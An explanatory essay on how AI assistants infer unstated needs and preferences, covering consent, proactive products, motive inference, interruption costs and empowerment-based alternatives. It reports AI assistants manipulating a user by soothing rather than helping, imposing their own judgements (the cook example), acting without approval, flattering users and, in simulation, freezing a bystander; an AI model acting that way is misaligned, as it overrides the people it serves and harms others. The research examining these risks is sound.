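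Consent is one way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. If the worker asks for help in learning to enjoy less sugary breakfasts, the machine has permission to try. The worker can't know in advance what the new taste will be like, so they are consenting to a process, such as a month of trying different fruit, with the freedom to stop. Consent given only afterwards is worth less. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her instead. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

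Another test, also used for defaults, is whether the machine is open about its influence. The simulated smokers might have chosen differently if the model had mentioned the risks. But openness isn't enough, because a daily doughnut can create a craving even if the machine warns that it will.

The most demanding test is whether the person would endorse the process, knowing how it works, both before and after the change. If we asked only afterwards, even the desire machine would pass. Asking only beforehand gives too much weight to the person's present opinions, since someone with a prejudice may not want to hear the argument that would cure it. The question should cover the method as well as the result, because a worker who has no wish to become a keen walker might still agree to hear the case for walking and try it for a week.

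The worker's totals can't reflect this because they include only the value of the mornings, not of changes in desire. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions assign values to such changes directly. Suppose the worker would give +40 to becoming someone who enjoys walks and −40 to becoming someone who craves doughnuts. By the worker's initial preferences, ten mornings of being urged to walk are then worth −10 + 40 = 30, and ten doughnuts are worth −10 − 40 = −50. Being left alone is worth 20, so under the same objective the walks are now better than being left alone and the doughnuts are worse.

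The record of snacks doesn't contain those two extra numbers, so the machine would have to ask the worker for them. It should do so before it starts to influence the worker, because a craving could change the answer. Some influence is also too gradual for anyone to have planned it. If the worker asked for a doughnut one Monday and never cancelled the order, the machine hasn't deceived anyone. It could still point out that the worker now takes a doughnut on 19 mornings out of 20, up from 16, and ask whether to carry on.

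## How do today's assistants handle needs nobody has stated?

Until recently, most AI assistants acted only when asked. In autumn 2026, three companies launched assistants that can start work on their own: Meta's Muse on 8 September, OpenAI's Dots on 29 September and Anthropic's Claude Duet on 21 October. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo had already written in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that assistants should understand people's goals and help without waiting for a prompt, as human assistants have long done for the wealthy.

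*Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes the companies as competing for a place in people's daily routines. Muse had a head start, with more than 10 million users by late October, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

### What the assistants do unprompted

OpenAI calls each of its assistants a dot. A dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Between conversations, the dot looks through those apps for ways to help. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) explains that this background work is read-only, so the dot can look at an inbox or calendar but can't change it. Since late October, some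 dots have also texted their users updates that might be relevant.

Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a Dot asks for approval before doing anything sensitive. Purchases through ChatGPT also need the user's approval. OpenAI at first limited Dots to its more expensive plans because they use a lot of computing power, but Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December.

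*Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an assistant for professionals and small business owners that sends a short brief each morning on the most important items in the user's connected apps. During the day it watches those apps and sends a message only when something needs attention. It checks with the user before acting for them. A separate program reviews its actions to block steps the user didn't ask for, and another checks its messages for leaks of sensitive information.

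Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot, an always-on agent, noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Unprompted help works well here because almost anyone who does paid work wants the money, so the dot needed little information about his preferences, and he could have rejected a wrong suggestion in a few seconds.

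Approval protects people less when the assistant decides to leave something out. Anthropic built Duet to judge what needs the user's attention and what can wait, and the user doesn't approve each judgement. Suppose it infers that someone is overworked and leaves a party invitation out of the morning brief. The interference is slight because the invitation is still in the inbox, but a person who relies on the brief may not look there until the party is over.

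### Guessing without a reward function

Today's assistants use a language model to infer what might help a user from the information available about them. They don't calculate a reward function for each user, as an IRL program would. In ChatGPT, the information can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

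ChatGPT's memory has improved in OpenAI's own tests, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Better adherence makes ChatGPT more useful to people whose stated preferences match what they want, but it doesn't help in the harder cases, where a preference is out of date or the person keeps acting against it.

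Suppose an assistant can see the office worker's snack orders and a chat from January in which the worker mentioned cutting down on sugar. The chat helps, and an ordinary IRL program wouldn't have it. But the assistant still has to decide whether the eight doughnuts are lapses from the January goal or a sign that the worker has abandoned it, and both explanations fit everything it has seen.

In IRL, the designer settles such a question with an explicit assumption, like a positive β or a particular strength of present bias. Anyone can change the assumption and rerun the program to see whether it still recommends fruit. A language model picks up its assumptions about lapses in training, and nobody writes them down, so they are harder to check even if they are better. We can ask the model why it suggested fruit, but its answer may not describe what produced the suggestion.

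### Inferring motives from screenshots

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that current assistants respond to what people do and ignore why they do it. If a student regularly gets ChatGPT to do their homework, such an assistant will help them finish it faster, even if they want to understand the subject. The paper describes a research system that also guesses at people's motives and writes those guesses out in words.

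Their method has four steps:

1. Record what the person does. The program takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and a language model turns them into factual observations. It can also start from chat logs. One observation might be that Amy asked for a more theoretical draft of her paper, then rejected the result as pretentious.
2. Group the observations from one day, or from one conversation. A second model looks for observations that conflict with each other or form a recurring pattern. It can put the same observation in several groups, or in none.
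3. Propose a motive for each group and keep a list of the evidence. From Amy's requests, the model infers that she wants AI to speed up her writing but that this clashes with her strong personal voice.
4. Treat these motives as new observations and group them across days or conversations. This helps to separate lasting motives from those that belong to one occasion.

Zhao and colleagues call the result a lattice because each observation can support several conclusions. In their example, someone spends the day on administrative tasks. This suggests that they take on too much if they also have a record of volunteering for extra work, or that they are putting off something harder if they have a list of unfinished priorities.

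The lattice keeps both explanations, whereas a Bayesian IRL program would give each a probability. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system tends to over-interpret behaviour, and one participant called its conclusions "dramatized". They suggest that it could estimate its own uncertainty or leave some behaviour uninterpreted, though nobody yet has a reliable way to make a language model do either.

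They then built an assistant called Dawn that uses these motives. It identifies what the person is working on, keeps the tasks where knowing the person should help, and picks the two most relevant motives for each. A language model uses those motives to propose an action, and the person can add information before Dawn carries it out.

An ordinary assistant proposed an outline to one participant who was writing a report on AI and social media. Dawn had inferred that she switched to social media to cope with difficult work, especially when she felt uncertain, so it proposed dividing the report into very small tasks with clear end points and scheduled breaks.

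### How well did it guess?

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves, 174 ratings in all. Some statements came from the lattice and others from an earlier method that mostly describes behaviour. Another 12 people rated 140 proposed actions for 35 of their own tasks. Half the actions came from Dawn and half from an assistant that had information about the task but not the person's motives.

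| What people rated | Scale | With inferred motives | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement reveals something important about me | −3 to 3 | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| The statement is accurate | −3 to 3 | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| The action addresses my underlying needs | 1 to 7 | 4.60 | 3.84 |
| The action is immediately useful | 1 to 7 | 4.87 | 4.87 |

The differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant. The drop in accuracy is not, but a study of only nine people could easily have missed a modest drop.

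Self-ratings are also a lenient test of accuracy. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same vague personality sketch, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of the lattice's conclusions are similarly broad. One participant agreed that they pursued several commitments without a single clear focus, which must be true of many students. Other conclusions are much more specific. The system detected that one man checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding competitions and his peers' salaries, and inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew about each habit but would not have connected them. A stricter test would mix in conclusions about other people and check whether participants rated the ones about themselves as more accurate.

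The ratings for Dawn mostly concern its proposals, not their results. When the researchers had Dawn carry out a sample of actions, it completed 72.2% of them, and participants rated the quality between neutral and "somewhat poorly". Nobody measured whether the woman with the report finished it sooner or felt less anxious about it. The experiment is good evidence that people like suggestions based on their motives, but only weak evidence that such suggestions meet their needs.

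The most revealing mistake involved a man who often cooked with friends. The system inferred that cooking took time away from his research and treated this as a problem. He agreed about the time but not that it was a problem, though the statement briefly made him wonder whether he cooked too much. The screenshots could show only how he divided his hours, so the system had added its own judgement about how he ought to divide them. A more persuasive assistant might have convinced him to give up evenings that he was right to value.

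Zhao and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, noting that AI systems often state subjective judgements with authority. They suggest that people edit Dawn's proposals or provide the first idea themselves. However, they also want the system to keep some sense of direction, because otherwise it would only reinforce whatever people already do. Editing a proposal only partly resolves this tension. If the cook deletes one plan for spending less time in the kitchen, the motive the system wrongly inferred will still shape the next one. He needs to be able to correct the motive too, and the lattice's list of evidence would help him find where the inference went wrong.

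Another participant, who was on spring break during the recording, thought several of the conclusions described how she was that week rather than how she usually is. More data would fix her problem but not the cook's.

### What people accept

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of how 305 people reacted, across 23 everyday scenarios, to assistants that took more or less initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, which leaves the final decision with them, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own.

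This fits the approval steps in Dots and Duet, and the distinction most people would draw between suggesting fruit to the office worker and cancelling the doughnuts.

But participants who resisted fully autonomous actions didn't always think those actions reduced their autonomy. They may have resisted for other reasons, such as fear of expensive mistakes. If so, their resistance could fade as assistants become more accurate, even though an accurate assistant that acts without asking takes just as many decisions away from its user. Mihale-Wilson concludes that designers can't assume people keep control by default, and that users must be able to see where help becomes interference.

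Acceptance is also weaker evidence about paternalism than it seems, because people can approve of an arrangement when it is described to them and regret it after living with it for a year.

### When is it worth interrupting?

An assistant that always asks first can become a nuisance. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's 2026 survey of research on always-on assistants, is organised around the rule that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit of acting is greater than the expected harm of interrupting. Researchers studied the harm of interruptions in detail between 1999 and 2017, when computers could do little that justified interrupting anyone. According to An, the people building today's far more capable assistants have rediscovered only fragments of that work.

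Counting the harm of interruptions changes the earlier calculation about asking and acting. The machine assigned a probability of 0.7 to the value of replacing the worker's doughnut with fruit being +2, and 0.3 to it being −3. Acting at once was worth 0.5, and asking a worker who never errs was worth 1.4. If the lost concentration from each question is a loss of c to the worker, asking is worth 1.4 − c.

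| Cost of a question, c | Ask | Replace the doughnut without asking | Do nothing | Best by the machine's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | Replace it |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | Replace it |

Once c, the penalty for asking, exceeds 0.9, the machine's calculation favors changing the worker's breakfast without asking. A machine designed to avoid bothering people may therefore do what Mihale-Wilson's participants resisted. A developer can prevent this by requiring approval for every change. The machine would then ask whenever c is below 1.4 and otherwise leave the doughnut alone, so the worker would sometimes miss out on fruit they would have welcomed.

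Calculating the table also requires knowing what the fruit is worth. Suppose the benefit of being right is only +1. With c = 1, asking is then worth 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and acting is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the machine should do nothing. With the table's larger benefit, it should act, even though its confidence about what the worker wants is the same.

An argues that the lack of a measure of benefit holds back the whole field. Health apps can learn when to interrupt because there is an agreed outcome to measure. An app that encourages walking, for example, can decide at random whether to send a reminder and then count the person's steps over the next half hour. A general-purpose assistant has no equivalent, because one useful message may prevent a missed flight and another may save a friendship, and no validated measure covers both. Developers therefore have no validated reward for teaching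 an assistant when to interrupt through reinforcement learning.

Developers could count how often people accept an assistant's offers, but this would favour offers that are easy to accept. A worker might accept a doughnut every morning and a dentist reminder only once a year, though the reminder could matter more. Thumbs-up ratings are also flawed, because people rate flattering chatbots highly even when the flattery harms them.

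One proposed benchmark assigns an explicit penalty to each interruption. Its scores distinguished several simple policies on 131.5 hours of labelled material. The benchmark is a useful first step, because an assistant that sends a message every five minutes should score badly. But it can only be as good as its labels, which depend on someone's judgement about which interruptions were worthwhile.

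### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both deal with goals that people haven't stated.

Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published for the model in January 2026, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too freely, and to consider people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Claude should care about a person's long-term well-being while respecting their right to make decisions about their own life. Anthropic regards flattery and manipulation as harmful, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy.

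The constitution also covers dependence on the model. Anthropic's test is whether the person would endorse that dependence on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. If they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. This would help the student with the homework only if the student has mentioned wanting to learn.

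OpenAI's Model Spec, which was revised several times during 2025, gives more weight to instructions. The model should follow the letter and spirit of an instruction, including what it implies, but should not pursue goals of its own. If a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader goals, the model can say so briefly, and should then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also wants agents to work within a scope the user has agreed to, which matches how people set up a dot.

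The two approaches would usually treat the office worker the same way. If the worker has talked about eating less sugar and then orders a doughnut, either model could mention the goal once and place the order. They differ more when a worker who has never mentioned sugar asks for a third doughnut of the day. Anthropic's rules treat the worker's health as itself a reason to consider saying something, though not to lecture or refuse, while OpenAI's require the reason to come from a goal the worker has expressed or implied.

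Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's own idea of what is good for people, which is what went wrong with the cook. OpenAI's is less likely to impose such an idea, but it may do little for someone who never states a goal. The difference matters more for assistants that act unprompted, because they often have no request to interpret.

Neither document provides a method for telling a lapse from a change of mind. If the worker mentioned cutting down on sugar in January and is still ordering doughnuts in June, one reminder is reasonable under both sets of rules. Both leave the model to judge whether to bring it up again in July.

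## What could AI aim at instead of inferred preferences?

An AI system can help people without aiming to satisfy the preferences it infers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets, and the same request can lead to different actions under each. Suppose the office worker tells the machine, "Bring me some fruit tomorrow." The table will hold doughnuts, porridge, a lemon, one apple and a fruit salad in sugary syrup.

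| Target | What the machine brings |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what the worker says | The lemon, because a lemon is a fruit |
| Expressed intentions: what the worker means | The fruit salad, because people eat it for breakfast |
| Revealed preferences: what the worker's behaviour suggests | A doughnut, because the worker took one on 8 days out of 10 |
| Informed preferences: what the worker would want if rational and informed | The apple, because the worker would avoid the syrup if they knew about it |
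| Interests: what is objectively best for the worker | Porridge, if it is the healthiest breakfast there |
| Values: what the machine morally ought to do, as the worker or society defines it | The fruit salad with a warning about the syrup, because a colleague can eat nothing on the table but the apple |

Gabriel finds a problem with each target. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and was ruined. Following intentions avoids this, but people can intend foolish or harmful things, and when a machine acts on needs people haven't expressed, there is often no intention for it to follow. Revealed preferences can be malicious, and behaviour provides little evidence of what people want in emergencies, which they rarely face. Someone with full information can still want to hurt themselves or others, so informed preferences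 need limits too. Interests are a steadier target because most people agree that health, education and friendship are good for a person, but stealing can be in someone's interest and still be wrong.

Gabriel therefore prefers values, in the form of principles that combine several of these elements. For example, a machine might follow a person's wishes unless doing so would harm someone else. Somebody then has to choose the principles, and Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose them, rather than to discover the true moral theory. The porridge, unlike the lemon, depends on somebody's view of what is good for the worker, in this case a healthy breakfast.

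### The case against preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist", breaks it into four claims and rejects them all.

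Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the claim that people act, at least roughly, to maximise a reward function. They argue that people make systematic mistakes, and that some choices involve values that don't fit on one scale. For example, someone might have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. They may prefer neither, yet not find the two equally good, since adding $10 to one option wouldn't settle the choice. A reward function can't represent this because it has to give each option a number. It also leaves out people's reasons for wanting things, which they would use to decide about anything new.

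Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also dispute the claim that a rational agent, and so a well-designed AI system, maximises expected utility. The usual argument for this claim is that anyone who doesn't can be exploited. For example, someone who can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, then swap that for the Paris job at a lower salary, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a simple defence, which is to refuse any option worse than one you have already turned down. They add that maximising utility is often too hard to compute, and that the theory doesn't establish which preferences are worth having.

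Preferentists also hold that serving one person means satisfying that person's preferences. But preferences vary with the situation, depend on other people and change over time, sometimes because of the AI system itself. RLHF is usually described as targeting human preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't. Raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than saying what they want for themselves.

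Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the remaining claim, that serving many people means satisfying their combined preferences. They doubt that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences without a further moral argument, or compute the best outcome for everyone. They also think that companies have no incentive to build a system with this aim, and that it would concentrate enormous power.

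Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, admitting when it is unsure what someone wants, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and refusing to harm others. If people can't agree, developers could use the norms those people would hypothetically agree on, or let each group run its own system where doing so doesn't affect anyone else.

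Under this approach, people still have to judge what good assistance is, and everyone affected shares in that judgement, though at present the companies write the rules. A claim about what people would agree to is also a prediction about them, so it is open to some of the same doubts as an inferred preference.

### In defence of preferences

If a machine brings the worker something other than what the worker prefers, somebody else's judgement has replaced the worker's. That is the simplest reason to keep preferences as the target, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi (1955) adds a more formal one. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the machine's, obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the machine does too. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted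 sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A machine with any other goal must break one of the axioms or sometimes go against what everyone prefers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people's preferences obey the axioms. Their claim is convincing for the choice between two countries but less so for the choice of breakfast. They accept reward functions for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. They also treat preferences as evidence of people's values and expect an assistant to learn what each user prefers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a machine may do with an inferred preference. Under either approach, the machine could infer that the worker probably prefers doughnuts, but a norm for good assistants might still require it to ask before bringing one.

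### Protecting the ability to choose

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even a machine that does exactly what people intend can be dangerous, because it can change what they intend. They simulated people receiving recommendations from a program that learned from the results of its earlier recommendations. The program could drastically change the simulated people's goals and values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggest fixed limits on how far AI can influence people's values. They also want AI systems to treat people's long-term agency, their power to control their own future, as a separate objective.

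As AI becomes more capable, Mitelut and colleagues want it to judge whether people are losing agency. This could be paternalistic in a new way. If the worker is happy never to think about breakfast again, a machine that protects their agency might insist that they keep choosing it.

A related proposal is to increase the range of outcomes a person can bring about, without guessing which one they want. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined a measure of this called empowerment:

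empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(aⁿ; sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the present state, aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and sₜ₊ₙ is the state n steps later. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions, given by the probabilities p(aⁿ). For one choice at the snack table, the results are:

| What the worker can get | Empowerment |
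|---|---|
| A doughnut, whatever the worker does | 0 bits |
| Doughnut or fruit, but the machine mixes them up one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Doughnut or fruit | 1 bit |
| Any of eight doughnuts that differ only in their sprinkles | 3 bits |

None of these figures depends on which item the worker wants, so the machine can calculate them without inferring the worker's preferences. But someone has to decide which outcomes count as different. If the designer counts doughnuts with different sprinkles as different outcomes, a choice among eight doughnuts scores higher than a choice between a doughnut and fruit.

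Finding the maximum is hard in large problems, so researchers often use effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual way of choosing. For a worker who takes the doughnut 80% of the time, this is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. It would be 1 bit if the worker tossed a coin and 0 if the worker always took the doughnut. A machine that maximised this number could raise it by making the worker less decided, or by ignoring a standing order for fruit on weekdays, since the order removes a choice.

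Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection to achieving goals. They propose measuring a person's power as

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over the goals g that the person might have. C(g) is the probability that they would achieve g if they had it, with a discount for delay. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has a power of log₂ k bits.

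Suppose the worker could always get a doughnut if they wanted one, but would give in to temptation on 8 mornings out of 10 if they wanted fruit. Ignoring delay, their power is log₂(1² + 0.2²), or about 0.06 bits. If the machine lets them order the evening before, and this guarantees they get whichever item they want, their power rises to 1 bit. The machine therefore has a reason to offer this help without deciding whether the worker wants fruit.

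But to work out C(g), the machine needs a model of what the worker would do with each possible goal, and it can't get one from the snack record. Still, a mistake may do less harm here than in ordinary IRL. If the worker is never tempted, the machine has made an unnecessary offer but hasn't brought the wrong breakfast. With several people, Heitzig and Potham's objective gives the most weight to those with the least power, and the designer decides how much weight that is. They have worked out the objective's consequences only in simplified situations.

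### Assistants trained to empower

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that writing predictable code gives programmers little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. For each training example, they picked a random point in a program and found the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stayed above a threshold. They then trained the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation.

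Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model without knowing which was which, and 14 said they would rather use the trained one. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and people accepted a larger share of them, 8.1% compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. The study is small and covers only short competition-style problems, but it suggests that people like an assistant that makes fewer but more useful suggestions.

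The method still relies on predicting people. A worker who takes a doughnut on 19 mornings out of 20 is highly predictable, so a snack machine built this way would bring a doughnut without asking, even if the worker was trying to break the habit. The designers have assumed that predictable choices aren't worth a person's time, and they decide how predictable a choice must be before the machine makes it.

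Empowering one person can also restrict others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes. Some assistants learned to increase the user's effective empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander was less empowered than with an assistant that acted at random.

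| What the assistant could do | Assistant empowers the user | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two kinds of assistant in the first two rows could be due to chance. When they could freeze the bystander, the assistants that inferred goals did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal.

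Yang and colleagues also tried assistants that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, giving both people equal weight. In 106 grids where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

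### Counting what people have reason to value

The capability approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed, avoids counting sprinkles because it considers only the things a person might have reason to do or be. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's notation to AI:

b = f(x; s, c)

A person has resources x, personal characteristics c and social conditions s, and chooses a way f of using the resources. The result, b, is what the person manages to do and be. Their freedom is the set of results they could choose. A worker whose arthritis prevents them from peeling oranges gains no freedom from having oranges on the table, but does gain some if a machine offers to peel the oranges.

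London and Heidari argue that real assistance must help people pursue their own life plans and must respect their right to a basic minimum in each important area. They reject a single utility function because it would let a large gain in one area make up for falling below the minimum in another. The person judges which plans are worth pursuing, but someone else has to set the minimum. Heitzig and Potham note that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is hard. London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for AI designers and ethicists, and don't currently intend it to be programmed into a machine.

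### Helping people decide for themselves

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma in which people who refuse AI's help may find modern life too complicated to manage, but people who let AI frame their choices may end up with "autocomplete for life". Koralus thinks large-scale nudging by AI would make this worse, because it could shape how a whole society thinks and weaken people's ability to learn from their own experience. Sunstein points out that any arrangement of choices influences people. Koralus replies that an arrangement nobody planned is different from one that experts designed, just as the unexplored Amazon is different from a designed garden.

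Koralus would have AI ask questions, as Socrates did, and leave the conclusions to the user. Instead of recommending fruit, the machine could ask what the worker wants from breakfast and whether the doughnuts provide it. But questions can steer too, because choosing whether to ask about sugar or enjoyment involves a judgment about what matters. The machine's designers, or the text it learned from, influence that judgment. The user can at least reply that the question is irrelevant.

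Some developers can already test a simple version of this with *HumanAgencyBench* (2025). In some of its tests, a simulated student asks for help with a question but doesn't want to be told the answer. An assistant scores well if it explains what the student needs to know and leaves the last step to them. Withholding the answer respects this student's wishes, but it would be more paternalistic if the student only wanted the answer.

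In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) draws on Kant to argue that AI should model people as agents who set their own ends, rather than as bundles of preferences to satisfy. In Wright's example, a patient knows that a treatment would be good for them overall but refuses it because they fear the pain. A machine that serves preferences might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, then force or manipulate them into having it. A Kantian machine would assume that the patient wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but it would not assume that they have chosen the treatment. It would respect the refusal, and then offer help with the fear.

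Wright's criticism applies less well to a machine that takes into account the patient's strong preference against manipulation. Wright replies that such a machine would still treat the patient like a child who won't take medicine, because it would value the patient's consent only as a means to their overall good. The Kantian machine also contains a moral judgement, that an adult's decision deserves respect even when it is bad. This judgement comes from Kant and the designers who follow him, though it leaves more decisions to the patient than the alternatives do. The machine must also find out which ends a person has set, and it can't do that from behaviour alone.

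### Aiming at a good life directly

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that developers keep AI safe and also train it to support flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. This is almost the opposite of staying neutral about what is good. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares AI safety to psychology in the twentieth century, when psychologists concentrated on mental illness and learned less about what makes a life go well. An AI system could likewise avoid every known harm without doing anyone much good. They suggest that a model trained to support flourishing might be less inclined to flatter people from the start, so developers wouldn't have to correct each fault separately. They offer a research programme and don't claim to have a full solution.

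Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that their approach could turn into paternalism. A system might have hidden assumptions about the good life built into it and push everyone towards the same few values in the name of kindness. To prevent this, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. Some users could choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others one that encourages their long-term development. They also want many independent bodies to oversee AI, so that no single company or government defines flourishing for everyone.

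Under this plan, the worker could ask for a machine that encourages healthy breakfasts, and the worker would make the judgement about sugar. But the machine needs a default for people who never choose a setting. People tend to keep defaults, so in practice the developer would decide for many of them how much encouragement they get and towards what.
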